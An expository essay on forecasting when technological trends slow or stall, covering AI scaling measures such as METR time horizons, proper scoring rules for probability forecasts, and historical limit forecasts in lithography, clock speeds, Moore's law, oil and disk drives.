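# Forecasting when a technological trend will stall: the record of experts and the methods for asking them about AI scaling

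## What counts as a stall, and how a forecast of one is scored

Technological trends are long-run changes in what a technology can do, what it costs or how widely people use it. Some continue at a roughly steady percentage rate for decades, as growth in the number of transistors on a computer chip did. No quantity can grow at such a rate forever, so governments, firms and investors who commit money years ahead ask experts when a trend will end. Experts have announced limits that engineers later passed, and have also predicted that growth would continue beyond the point where it stopped.

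People now ask the same question about artificial intelligence. *AI scaling* means improving AI systems by using more computing power, data and money, either in training (when software adjusts a system's internal numbers to fit examples) or later, when the system is in use. METR, a nonprofit research organisation, measures the resulting systems' progress. Some of the forecasts come from superforecasters, people selected for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Others come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

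### What goes in and what comes out

An input trend tracks resources: training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system), data, spending and electric power. An output trend tracks what the systems can do, which is much harder to measure.

METR's answer is the *time horizon*. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR has over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to do them and records how long they take, though for some tasks it has only an expert's estimate. An AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results, running from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and an 80% version works the same way. The horizon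 measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a system can run unattended. A system with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The research organisation Epoch AI takes a different route. Single benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems, tend to saturate within one to three years, Epoch AI notes: the best systems score near 100% and the test can no longer tell them apart. A chart of one benchmark will therefore flatten whether or not AI does. The Epoch Capabilities Index stitches together 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and puts all systems on one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

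expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. A system whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Two of the benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but differ so much in steepness that raising a score from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 13 index points on one and about 35 on the other.

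The index's scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. But changes in slope are meaningful, and Epoch treats a steeper or flatter line as faster or slower progress. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so a straight line on the index corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon.

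How do inputs and outputs hang together? Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive an answer from a small model. They assume that the time horizon Y depends only on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency A of the algorithms that use it. It follows that

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when C × A rises by 1%. They assume next that better algorithms come out of experiments, and that computing power is what limits the experiments. Algorithms then improve in proportion to the growth of experimental compute, and the whole right-hand side moves with compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the horizon. Fed with OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model delays the first system with a one-month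 horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033.

The result depends on the assumptions that γ is constant and that there is a bottleneck in computing power. If γ falls as systems grow, outputs will slow even while inputs keep growing at the same pace. Whitfill and colleagues tested γ on two families of models, each made up of models that differ in size but share their algorithms. They found a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales, with some levelling off at the top. Part of the levelling disappeared when they corrected for how efficiently the developers had trained the larger models. They do not call the evidence decisive, and two families are hardly enough to make it so.

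Suppose instead that something other than computing power speeds up algorithmic progress, such as more researchers or AI systems that do research. Output growth can then slow less than compute growth. If half of output growth comes from compute and half from algorithms that improve regardless of compute, halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of output by only a quarter.

There is some evidence of such a gap, in the direction of acceleration. METR spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* quotes METR's finding that the company's benchmark scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that faster scaling of training compute was not the cause. METR credits most of the acceleration to AI assistance.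 The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysing the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the estimate. The finding about training compute also does not show what happened to experimental compute, which is a major input in Whitfill's model. Still, a forecast of a slowdown in chips or spending is not by itself a forecast of a slowdown in what AI can do.

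### Slowdown, stall and limit

A *slowdown* is a fall in a trend's growth rate below a stated fraction of its earlier rate, over a stated period. A *stall* is a slowdown that brings growth close to zero. A *limit forecast* is a forecast that a trend will slow or stop, by some date or at some level of performance.

A forecast of a slowdown can be scored only if the forecaster specifies how much growth must slow and for how long. One workable definition is growth below half the earlier rate for twelve months. A quantity that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. At half that rate, it doubles every eight months and grows about 2.8-fold in a year. A common mistake is to halve eightfold to fourfold, which ignores compounding. A trend can therefore meet this definition while the quantity nearly triples in a year. If a stall means a tenth of the earlier rate, the same quantity would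 still grow by 23% a year.

"Earlier" also needs a date. Whitfill and colleagues use a doubling time of seven months for METR's horizon over 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, gives a later figure of four months. If the horizon took six months to double next year, that would be a slowdown from the four-month baseline but not from the seven-month one.

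In AI, the measure used to score a forecast also keeps changing. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and early models' by less. This flattened the curve a little without any change in AI. METR also labelled measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had. Epoch's index has a milder form of the problem because Epoch fits all the data jointly, so a model's score can shift when new models or tests are added.

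Measuring progress in human task time may also make steady improvement look like a stall. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the time horizons of 26 systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. The horizons of systems that improved at an even pace would therefore grow quickly through the first range and then appear to slow.

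METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the update. According to Newsroom America's account of the results, some abilities kept improving exponentially while judgment lagged. For instance, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that on real work inside OpenAI, the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. That period is too short for a twelve-month rule. But one output trend can slow while another does not, so a question about "AI progress" can't be answered unless it specifies which trend it means.

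Poorly defined targets have already made AI forecasts much less useful. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews a survey in which the median expert date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. The second target also requires firms to put the machines to work, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of 69 years. Different framings of a single definition shifted answers by another ten to fifteen years. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training and the same data still disagree widely once the definitions are fixed.

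A limit forecast should also state which kind of limit it predicts. Physical limits follow from laws of nature, and no amount of spending can change them; no signal will outrun light. An economic limit is the point at which the next step costs more than anyone will pay. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound until 2003, and no physical law prevented it from continuing, but few routes earned enough to cover its costs. A third kind of limit applies only to one technical approach. Propellers lose efficiency as their tips near the speed of sound, which capped the speed of propeller aircraft, but jet engines then allowed aircraft to fly faster. An engineer who correctly forecast the propeller's limit would still have been wrong to forecast a stall in aircraft speed.

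AI has candidates for the last kind of stall. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Whether that difficulty stops the trend or only the method depends on what else researchers develop. Growth may also slow because people decide to slow it. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary global slowdown. A forecaster who expects a technical limit and one who expects a treaty could both give a 60% chance of a stall by 2029 for very different reasons, so the question should state whether a deliberate pause counts.

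### What makes a probability good

Nobody knows when a slowdown will come, so the useful forecasts are probabilities. A single probability is almost never simply right or wrong, so judging a forecaster requires many forecasts.

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Roger Cooke's calibration score, which is used to weight experts, measures this match. *Sharpness* is how narrow or decisive a forecast is, whether or not it proves right. Suppose ten of a hundred trends will slow next year. A forecaster who gives each trend a 10% chance of slowing is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help tell the trends apart. Another forecaster gives 50% to twenty of the trends and zero to the other eighty, and all ten slowdowns fall among the twenty. She is also calibrated, and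 her forecasts are much more useful because they correctly rule out eighty trends.

Experts often forecast dates and quantities as ranges. *Interval coverage* is the share of true values that fall inside those ranges, and for 90% intervals it should be about 90%. An expert can easily fake coverage of exactly 90% by giving nine ranges too wide to miss and one so absurd that it must miss.

The *hazard rate* is the probability that a trend ends in the next year, given that it has lasted until now. With a constant hazard of 10%, a trend has a 59% chance of surviving five years (0.9⁵) and a 50% chance of surviving about six and a half. Hazard rates make forecasts over different periods comparable. A 30% chance of ending within three years equals a constant hazard of 11% a year, and an 80% chance equals 42%.

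### Scoring rules

Comparing forecasters requires a formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a penalty. The obvious formula, the distance between the two, is a bad one because forecasters can lower their expected penalty by exaggerating. Someone who believes that a slowdown has a 30% chance expects a penalty of 0.42 if he reports 30%, but only 0.30 if he reports zero.

A *proper scoring rule* (strictly proper, in statisticians' terms) gives forecasters their best expected score only if they report what they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews these rules and gives the three that matter most here, all written so that lower scores are better. Let p be the stated probability of the slowdown, and let y be 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not.

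Brier score = (p − y)²

Logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

The Brier score is proper, meaning that forecasters minimize their expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes q and reports p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term is uncertainty that does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q.

Say that Ann gives 30% to a slowdown by a set date and Ben gives 80%.

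| | Brier, slowdown happens | Brier, no slowdown | Logarithmic, slowdown happens | Logarithmic, no slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| Ben, 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |

Someone who reports 50% gets 0.25 on the Brier score and 0.69 on the logarithmic score whether or not the trend stalls. Ben scores better than Ann when he is right and worse when he is wrong, because his forecast is more extreme. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) describes this as a balance between rewarding well-justified sharpness and penalising unjustified overconfidence. The two calibrated forecasters with their hundred trends illustrate the reward for sharpness. The one who gave every trend 10% averages 0.09 on the Brier score, and the sharper one averages 0.05.

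One outcome is not enough to show who is the better forecaster. If slowdowns of this kind happen less than 55% of the time, Ann's 30% has the better expected Brier score, and above that Ben's 80% does. On the logarithmic score, the crossing point is 56%, so the two rules favour different forecasters when the rate is between 55% and 56%. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently however much data comes in. Organisers should therefore choose the rule before they see the results.

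The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. If two forecasters give a slowdown a 1% and a 0.1% chance and it happens, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.98 and 0.998. Their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 6.9, and a forecast of zero would receive an infinite penalty. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) records the old complaint that the logarithmic score has no upper limit and reacts strongly to small changes in the forecast. Whether that is a fault depends on the use. Someone who has to survive rare events may well want a heavy penalty for forecasts that call them impossible.

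Another advantage of the logarithmic score is that its sum over many questions measures the probability the forecaster gave to all the outcomes together, as *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains. This holds only if the events are independent. AI chips, data centres and spending rise and fall together, so five questions about them may test a forecaster little more than one would.

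For a forecast that spreads probability over many dates, the usual rule is the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

In the formula, y is the date of the slowdown and F(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to a slowdown by date x. The term 1{y ≤ x} is 0 for dates before the slowdown and 1 from then on. The formula takes the Brier score for "will it have happened by this date?" and adds it up over every date.

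Unlike the logarithmic score, the CRPS gives credit for probability placed close to the actual date. Suppose the slowdown comes in 2030, and two forecasters each gave that year 20%. The first put the remaining 80% on 2029, and the second put it on 2027. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to what happened, so both receive a penalty of 1.61. The CRPS penalty is 0.64 years for the first and 1.92 for the second. For a forecaster who names one date with certainty, the CRPS is the number of years by which that date misses.

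The CRPS assumes that a forecast has a finite average, but a forecast that gives some chance, say 20%, that the trend never slows does not have one. Organisers can avoid this problem by adding up the penalties only up to a fixed end date.

### Two ways to be wrong

Much writing on failed predictions reduces forecasts to yes or no, so a forecast about whether a trend will slow can be wrong in two ways. A *false alarm* is a forecast slowdown that did not happen when or where the forecaster said it would. A *missed stall* is a slowdown that happened when experts had forecast that the trend would continue. The example below uses invented figures for a panel of experts forecasting 100 trends, 20 of which slow.

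| | Trend slows | Trend continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts forecast a slowdown** | 12 correct | 18 false alarms |
| **Experts forecast continuation** | 8 missed stalls | 62 correct |

Two authors can count correctly from the same panel and reach different conclusions about expert forecasts. An author who collects famous forecasts of a limit looks only at the top row, finds that 60% of them were wrong, and would naturally conclude that such forecasts should be ignored. Experts seem complacent to an author who studies only industries that stalled, because the left-hand column shows that they missed 40% of those cases.

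The overall share of correct answers is not enough to judge a forecaster. The panel is right 74 times out of 100, while a forecaster who always says "the trend will continue" is right 80 times but never warns of a slowdown. A forecaster who always predicts a slowdown catches all 20 but raises 80 false alarms. Telling these forecasters apart requires all four cells, and historians are least likely to record the bottom right-hand one, where no slowdown was forecast and none happened.

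How many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed stall depends on how much harm each does to the person using the forecast. If a missed stall does four times as much harm as a false alarm, it is worth preparing once the probability of a slowdown passes 20%. If a false alarm does four times as much harm, the threshold is 80%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes a scoring rule built around such a threshold, which counts only whether a forecast fell above or below it. A lender with a 20% threshold, who would lose heavily if demand for data centres dried up, should prepare on either Ann's forecast of 30% or Ben's of 80%. A firm that would be harmed as much by a needless retreat as by a missed stall has a threshold of 50%, so it should prepare on Ben's forecast but not on Ann's.

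## Chips, oil and disk drives: forecasts of the end of a trend and what followed

Chip engineers have raised false alarms and missed a stall, and the 2001 edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) contains both errors. The ITRS was a 15-year outlook that the chip industries of Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States wrote together. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) counts more than 800 contributors to the 2001 edition. They expected chipmakers to need something other than ordinary light to print the finest circuits of 2010, but chipmakers went on using light to print the most advanced chips for years afterwards. They also expected processors to run at 11.5 GHz in 2010, but speeds levelled off near 4 GHz.

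### Printing chips with light

In optical lithography, a machine shines light through a patterned template (the mask), and a lens focuses the image on a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical (the resist). Finer lines make smaller circuits, which run faster and cooler. Experts have confidently forecast the end of the method since 1977, because light has a much longer wavelength than X-rays or electron beams. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, investigated why these forecasts were repeatedly wrong. She gathered data on every development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people.

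The forecasts rested on a formula from optics:

smallest line = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle, and k covers everything else, including the resist and process control. In the late 1970s experts assumed a k of 1, a shortest practical wavelength of about 240 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre) and a largest useful aperture of 0.167. That gives 240 / 0.167, or about 1,440 nm.

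The aperture figure came partly from the people who used the machines. A wafer is never perfectly flat, so the image has to stay sharp over some distance above and below it. This depth of focus equals 0.5 × wavelength / aperture², and chipmakers wanted it to be three times the width of the smallest line. With k at 1, that means

0.5 × wavelength / aperture² = 3 × wavelength / aperture

The wavelength cancels out, and the aperture comes to one sixth.

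| When | Limit for optical methods | What it assumed | What light later achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–80 | 1,400 nm | Aperture 0.167, wavelength 240 nm, k = 1 | Well under 1,000 nm by 1994 |
| 1980s | 900 nm | Much larger lenses, older 436 nm light | 130 nm by 2001 |
| Late 1980s | 500 nm | Much larger lenses, 240 nm light | 130 nm by 2001 |
| About 1994 | 200 nm | Also better resists and process control | 130 nm by 2001 |

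Henderson derives the 900 and 500 nm limits from the formula for successively better lenses; they are not forecasts by named experts. The 200 nm limit was a forecast, and leading chipmakers were expected to stop using light to pattern chips within three or four years. According to Semiconductor Digest, the industry reached 130 nm in 2001, a year ahead of its 1999 roadmap.

The 1977 forecast failed because the values it assumed changed, although the law of optics behind it held throughout. The machines of the time used mirrors, which are very hard to build with an aperture above 0.167. Machines with glass lenses, which can have larger apertures, appeared in 1978. Nikon and Canon entered the industry and made a series of breakthroughs in lens-making, which experts had considered a mature craft. Chipmakers also learned to manage with a depth of focus equal to the line width, which by the same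 algebra allows an aperture of 0.5. Better resists and process control cut k to about 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. With k and the aperture both at 0.5 and the wavelength still at 240 nm, the smallest line is 240 nm wide, a sixth of the original limit.

Henderson argues that years of small improvements to one design had led engineers to treat the lenses they could buy and the tolerances their customers asked for as fixed. They therefore mistook the limit of one technical approach for a physical limit.

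They were also too hopeful about the replacements. They expected X-ray or electron-beam machines to take over before 1990, and IBM alone invested more than a billion dollars in X-ray lithography. X-ray masks have to be as small as the finished pattern, while optical masks can be five times its size because a lens shrinks the image. Robust X-ray masks proved surprisingly hard to make. The first X-ray machines were meant to print lines of 1,000 to 1,500 nm, but by 1994 they needed to reach about 100 nm to displace optical machines.

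Henderson concludes that it may be fundamentally misleading to derive a technology's limits from its internal structure. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one technology, especially one she chose because it had lasted unexpectedly long. But her study gives a good reason to list the numbers that go into a "physical" limit and ask who might be able to change each one. She also notes that if X-ray machines had arrived on schedule, historians could have told a tidy story in which the limit followed from the physics. The forecast would have rested on the same shaky assumptions, and nobody would have noticed.

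### "Without some invention"

The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Lithography* predicted that optical lithography would work through the 65 nm generation, due in 2007, but not for the 45 nm generation, due in 2010. (The nanometre figures refer to half the distance between neighbouring lines in a memory chip.) The roadmap's chart of options for 45 nm listed only alternatives to optical lithography, such as electron beams and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) radiation, which needs mirrors because glass absorbs it.

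Harry Levinson, who chaired the roadmap's US lithography group, presented the same forecast with a condition. In *The end of optical on the ITRS lithography roadmap* (2002), he wrote that a new technology would be necessary "without some invention that significantly changes the way optical lithography is practiced".

Engineers then put water between the lens and the wafer. In air, no lens can have an aperture above 1, and k cannot fall below 0.25 for dense lines printed in one exposure. Light of 193 nm can therefore do no better than 193 × 0.25, or about 48 nm, which falls just short. Water raises the largest practical aperture to about 1.35 and lowers the limit to about 36 nm. The roadmap had relied on a shorter wavelength, 157 nm, but the industry dropped it before volume production. In 2015 the lithographer Chris Mack wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* that chipmakers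 still used 193 nm immersion machines to make advanced chips. For the finest features, they exposed the wafer twice. EUV, once expected as early as 2004, had not yet replaced these machines.

The roadmap's version of the forecast was wrong. It ruled out optical methods at 45 nm, but they reached that size. Someone who had invested in electron-beam machines because of the roadmap would have lost money, regardless of what Levinson wrote in a trade magazine.

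I think Levinson's version holds up on a plain reading of its condition, because immersion removed a limit that no improvement to a lens in air could have removed. One can object that microscopists had used immersion since the nineteenth century and that chipmakers kept the same light and much of the same equipment. But the condition is so broad that almost anything that got light to 45 nm would have met it, which makes the forecast nearly impossible to refute. The forecast should also have included the probability of such an invention. If Levinson had given the invention a 30% chance, and light a 95% chance of failing without it, the overall probability of failure would have been about 67% (0.7 × 0.95). That forecast would have received a Brier penalty of 0.44, compared with 1 for a forecast that light would certainly fail.

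### The stall in clock speeds

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps the processor takes each second. In 1989, Intel engineers forecast that processors would run at over 250 MHz in 2000, and the actual figure was about six times higher. Gelsinger (2001), in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, recalled that underestimate and forecast 20 to 30 GHz for 2010. Route Fifty's *Intel exec* (2002) reports that a year later Pat Gelsinger, by then Intel's chief technology officer, told a trade show that the typical desktop computer would have a 30 GHz processor by 2010, and that the Pentium 4, then Intel's current design, had room to reach 10 GHz.

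News broke in October 2004 that Intel had abandoned its plans for a 4 GHz Pentium. Its fastest processor at the time ran at 3.6 GHz, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Intel stops the clock race* (2004).

| Forecast by | Target year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 1989 | 2000 | Over 250 MHz | About 1.5 GHz |
| ITRS, 2001 | 2004 | 4.0 GHz | 3.6 GHz |
| ITRS, 2001 | 2007 | 6.7 GHz | 4.7 GHz at most |
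| ITRS, 2001 | 2010 | 11.5 GHz | Under 4 GHz on desktops |
| Intel, 2001 | 2010 | 20 to 30 GHz | Under 4 GHz on desktops |

The ITRS forecast was nearly right for three years, so a check in 2004 would have found little wrong with it.

The trend had depended on a rule that Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues published in 1974. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its former size and lower the voltage by the same factor, the transistor takes up about half the area (0.7²). It also switches in 0.7 of the time, so the clock can run about 1.4 times as fast. Its power use is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency, so it falls by about half too (0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4). Power per unit area therefore stays the same, and for decades each generation of chips ran faster without getting hotter.

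The rule broke down because the voltage could not keep falling. A transistor turns on when its input passes a threshold voltage, and the threshold has to fall along with the supply voltage or the transistor becomes slow. But as the threshold falls, the current leaking through transistors that are supposed to be off grows exponentially. If the voltage stays fixed, the same shrink gives 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, so each transistor uses about as much power as before in half the area, and heat per square millimetre doubles with every generation. Designers could have built faster chips, but few customers would have paid to power and cool them. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives power as the principal reason for the stall and calls further increases in speed economically questionable.

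Engineers knew all this beforehand. In October 2003, ACM Queue published a warning that voltage reductions would have to slow or even stop once leakage made up about half of total power. Gelsinger's own 2001 paper showed that power use would become "prohibitively large" if the trends continued, and recommended putting several processors on one chip, which Intel later did. He forecast 20 to 30 GHz anyway. One plausible reason is that Intel's engineers had made a forecast in 1989 that they thought was bold, and it had turned out to be far too low.

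The ITRS did forecast a slowdown. Kahng explains that only half of the past gains in clock speed had come from smaller transistors. The rest had come from giving the processor less to do in each tick, and little more could be gained that way. The 2001 edition therefore forecast that clock speeds would double about every three years instead of every two, and about every five years after 2010. The actual slowdown was much deeper. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *A decade at the ceiling*, a desktop chip from about ten years after the stall reached 4.4 GHz at its peak. Growth from 3.6 GHz to 4.4 GHz in a decade is 2% a year, against 48% a year during the 1990s, which counts as a stall even if the definition requires growth to fall to a tenth of its earlier rate.

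Other measures of the same chips kept improving. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012), which draws its trend line by eye, estimates that the speed at which processors ran a single sequence of instructions rose 28-fold between 1996 and 2004 (52% a year) and 4.6-fold over the next eight years (21% a year). By a half-rate rule, this is a slowdown but not a stall. The number of transistors on a desktop chip rose about elevenfold over the decade in which clock speed barely changed. Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) shows that performance on a standard set of test programs was still improving in 2024.

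The ITRS roadmap can reasonably be scored as a forecast, although it was partly meant as a list of targets for suppliers and Kahng names "requirement" versus "prediction" as one of its tensions. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Executive Summary* (2001) says the roadmap "predicts the main trends" over 15 years, and readers took it that way. The chart *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, for example, uses ITRS projections as its data for 2001 to 2016. The ITRS did not cut its expected growth in clock speeds from 17% a year to about 8% until the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2007 Edition Executive Summary* (2007). Even at the lower rate, clock speeds would have risen from 4.7 GHz in 2007 to about 8 GHz in 2014.

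### Moore's law and the forecasts of its slowing

Some limit forecasts have been accurate. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and forecast that this would continue for ten years. In 1975 he forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to two years. According to Mack's article, Moore attributed about half of past growth to smaller components and larger chips, and the rest to layouts that wasted less space. Intel was about to release a type of memory chip with no wasted space left to remove, so he expected the gains from layout to end. Part of this reasoning proved wrong, because the memory was too error-prone and Intel gave it up, but processors did settle into a doubling time of about two years.

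The 2010 update of the ITRS also looks like a success at first sight. It forecast that growth would slow from about the end of 2013, with transistor counts doubling only every three years. Draft slides by Allan (2010) already put memory chips on a three-year cycle. EMSNow's *Intel's CEO says Moore's Law is slowing to a three-year cadence* reports that more than a decade later Gelsinger, by then Intel's chief executive, said the doubling time was now "closer to every three years".

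The roadmap had forecast a three-year cycle many times before. It did so in 1994, but chipmakers kept to two years. The 1999 edition forecast that 100 nm would arrive in 2005, and the 2001 edition moved the date forward to 2003. The 2001 edition again expected memory chips to return to a three-year cycle, and Kahng's slide adds, "but….so we have said before". Anyone who forecasts the same slowdown in edition after edition will be right eventually. The 2010 forecast deserves credit, but it should be judged together with the earlier false alarms.

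Whether Moore's law has ended also depends on which version of it one means. In 1965 Moore described the number of components per chip that made each component least expensive. By the late 1970s people applied the law to the most complex chips, and then mainly to memory. In a popular version, computer performance doubles every 18 months. Moore's 1975 chart had no chips from 1965 to 1968 because he could find none that came close to the most complex design possible, but readers of later reprints saw an unbroken trend. Mack argues that since the early 2000s the law has been more about cost than performance. He thought the cost per transistor might stop falling around 2015, but he expected the law's meaning to change again.

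Whether Moore's law has ended can depend on which of these versions is used. The one about speed broke down in the mid-2000s. For transistor counts, the doubling time has lengthened from two years to three. That leaves growth at two thirds of its earlier rate, which doesn't count as a slowdown under a rule that requires growth to fall by half. An expert who forecast in 2000 that Moore's law would end within ten years could claim to have been right based on speed, and a colleague who disagreed could claim the same based on transistor counts.

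### Always ten years away

Mark Bohr, a senior engineer at Intel, joked that "the end of Moore's Law is always 10 years away", in the wording that Versatek gives. He lived up to it. McGrath (2012), in *Intel's Bohr sees at least 10 more years of scaling*, reported that Bohr saw no end for at least a decade. Around the law's fiftieth anniversary in 2015, according to *Intel Predicts Moore's Law to Last Another 10 Years*, he gave it probably only ten more years. (The two statements differ, since "at least ten years" sets a minimum and doesn't name a likely date.)

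The joke makes such forecasts sound foolish, but they can be perfectly coherent. Suppose a forecaster always puts the median end date ten years ahead, so that the trend has an even chance of lasting that long. This corresponds to a constant hazard rate h:

(1 − h)¹⁰ = 0.5, so h = 6.7% a year

Under a constant hazard, a trend's age doesn't affect how much longer it is likely to last. A forecaster who puts the median end date ten years away can, if the trend survives those ten years, repeat the forecast without contradiction.

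A forecaster who repeats a median of ten years for thirty years gives the trend a probability of 0.5³, or one in eight, of lasting that long. If the trend does last, that doesn't prove the forecaster wrong, but it favours anyone who expected a longer trend. A rival whose median was thirty years gave the same outcome a probability of one half, four times as much. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely to be right should now give the rival an 80% probability of being right. The logarithmic penalties are 2.08 for the first forecaster and 0.69 for the rival.

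A forecaster who is unsure of the hazard rate should therefore lengthen her forecast as the trend survives. If she starts by assuming all hazard rates are equally likely, a trend that has lasted T years has an even chance of lasting T more, so after thirty years she would forecast another thirty rather than ten. But transistors get closer to the size of atoms with each shrink, so the hazard may rise, which is a reason to shorten the forecast. A constant answer of ten years makes sense if the two effects cancel out. Bohr may have had good grounds for thinking they do, but giving the same answer each time is not evidence of it.

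### Oil in the United States and in the world

The best-known successful forecast of a limit concerns oil. In 1956 the Shell geologist M. King Hubbert forecast US production with a bell-shaped curve. The area under the curve is all the oil that producers will ever extract, so an estimate of that total, combined with production so far, roughly determines when production peaks. Hubbert used two estimates of the total: 150 billion barrels, which put the peak at about 1965, and 200 billion, which put it at about 1970. US production peaked in 1970, at about 9.6 million barrels a day.

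An error in the estimate of how much oil there was had a limited effect on the forecast, since a third more oil delayed the peak by only five years. Production was growing fast and would soon use up the difference. Drillers had also explored the United States more thoroughly than any other large oil region, so geologists had a fair idea of what conventional wells could still produce.

Hubbert assumed that the world's recoverable oil totalled 1,250 billion barrels and forecast that production would peak around 2000 at about 12.5 billion barrels a year. Actual production in 2000 was about twice that and still rising, and the world has since pumped more than the total he assumed. Later forecasters did little better. In 1998 Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère forecast that conventional oil would peak before 2010, and Kenneth Deffeyes, who had worked with Hubbert at Shell, later settled on the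 end of 2005. Production of conventional crude did roughly level off in those years, which partly supports their forecasts, but total oil production kept growing, and most people who worried about peak oil were worried about the total.

US oil production fell to about 5 million barrels a day in 2008. Horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing then let companies extract oil from shale, and in 2018 output passed its 1970 peak. Hubbert was right about the turning point and about almost four decades of mostly lower production, which is long enough for planning purposes. If his claim was that US production would never be so high again, he was wrong. As with lithography, the limit applied to the methods in use at the time.

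### Disk drives

In 2009 Mark Kryder, a former chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate, and Chang Soo Kim missed a coming stall in hard disks. They compared disks with the memory technologies that might replace them by 2020, and assumed that the amount of data per square inch of disk would keep growing by about 40% a year. That would have been a fortyfold increase over eleven years, but the density of the disks on sale rose perhaps two- or threefold.

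The obstacle was known. Disks store data in tiny magnetic grains, which lose their magnetisation at room temperature if they are too small. Materials that hold magnetisation better are harder to write on. The industry solved this by briefly heating each spot with a laser during writing, but drives that do this reached large-scale production only in the 2020s.

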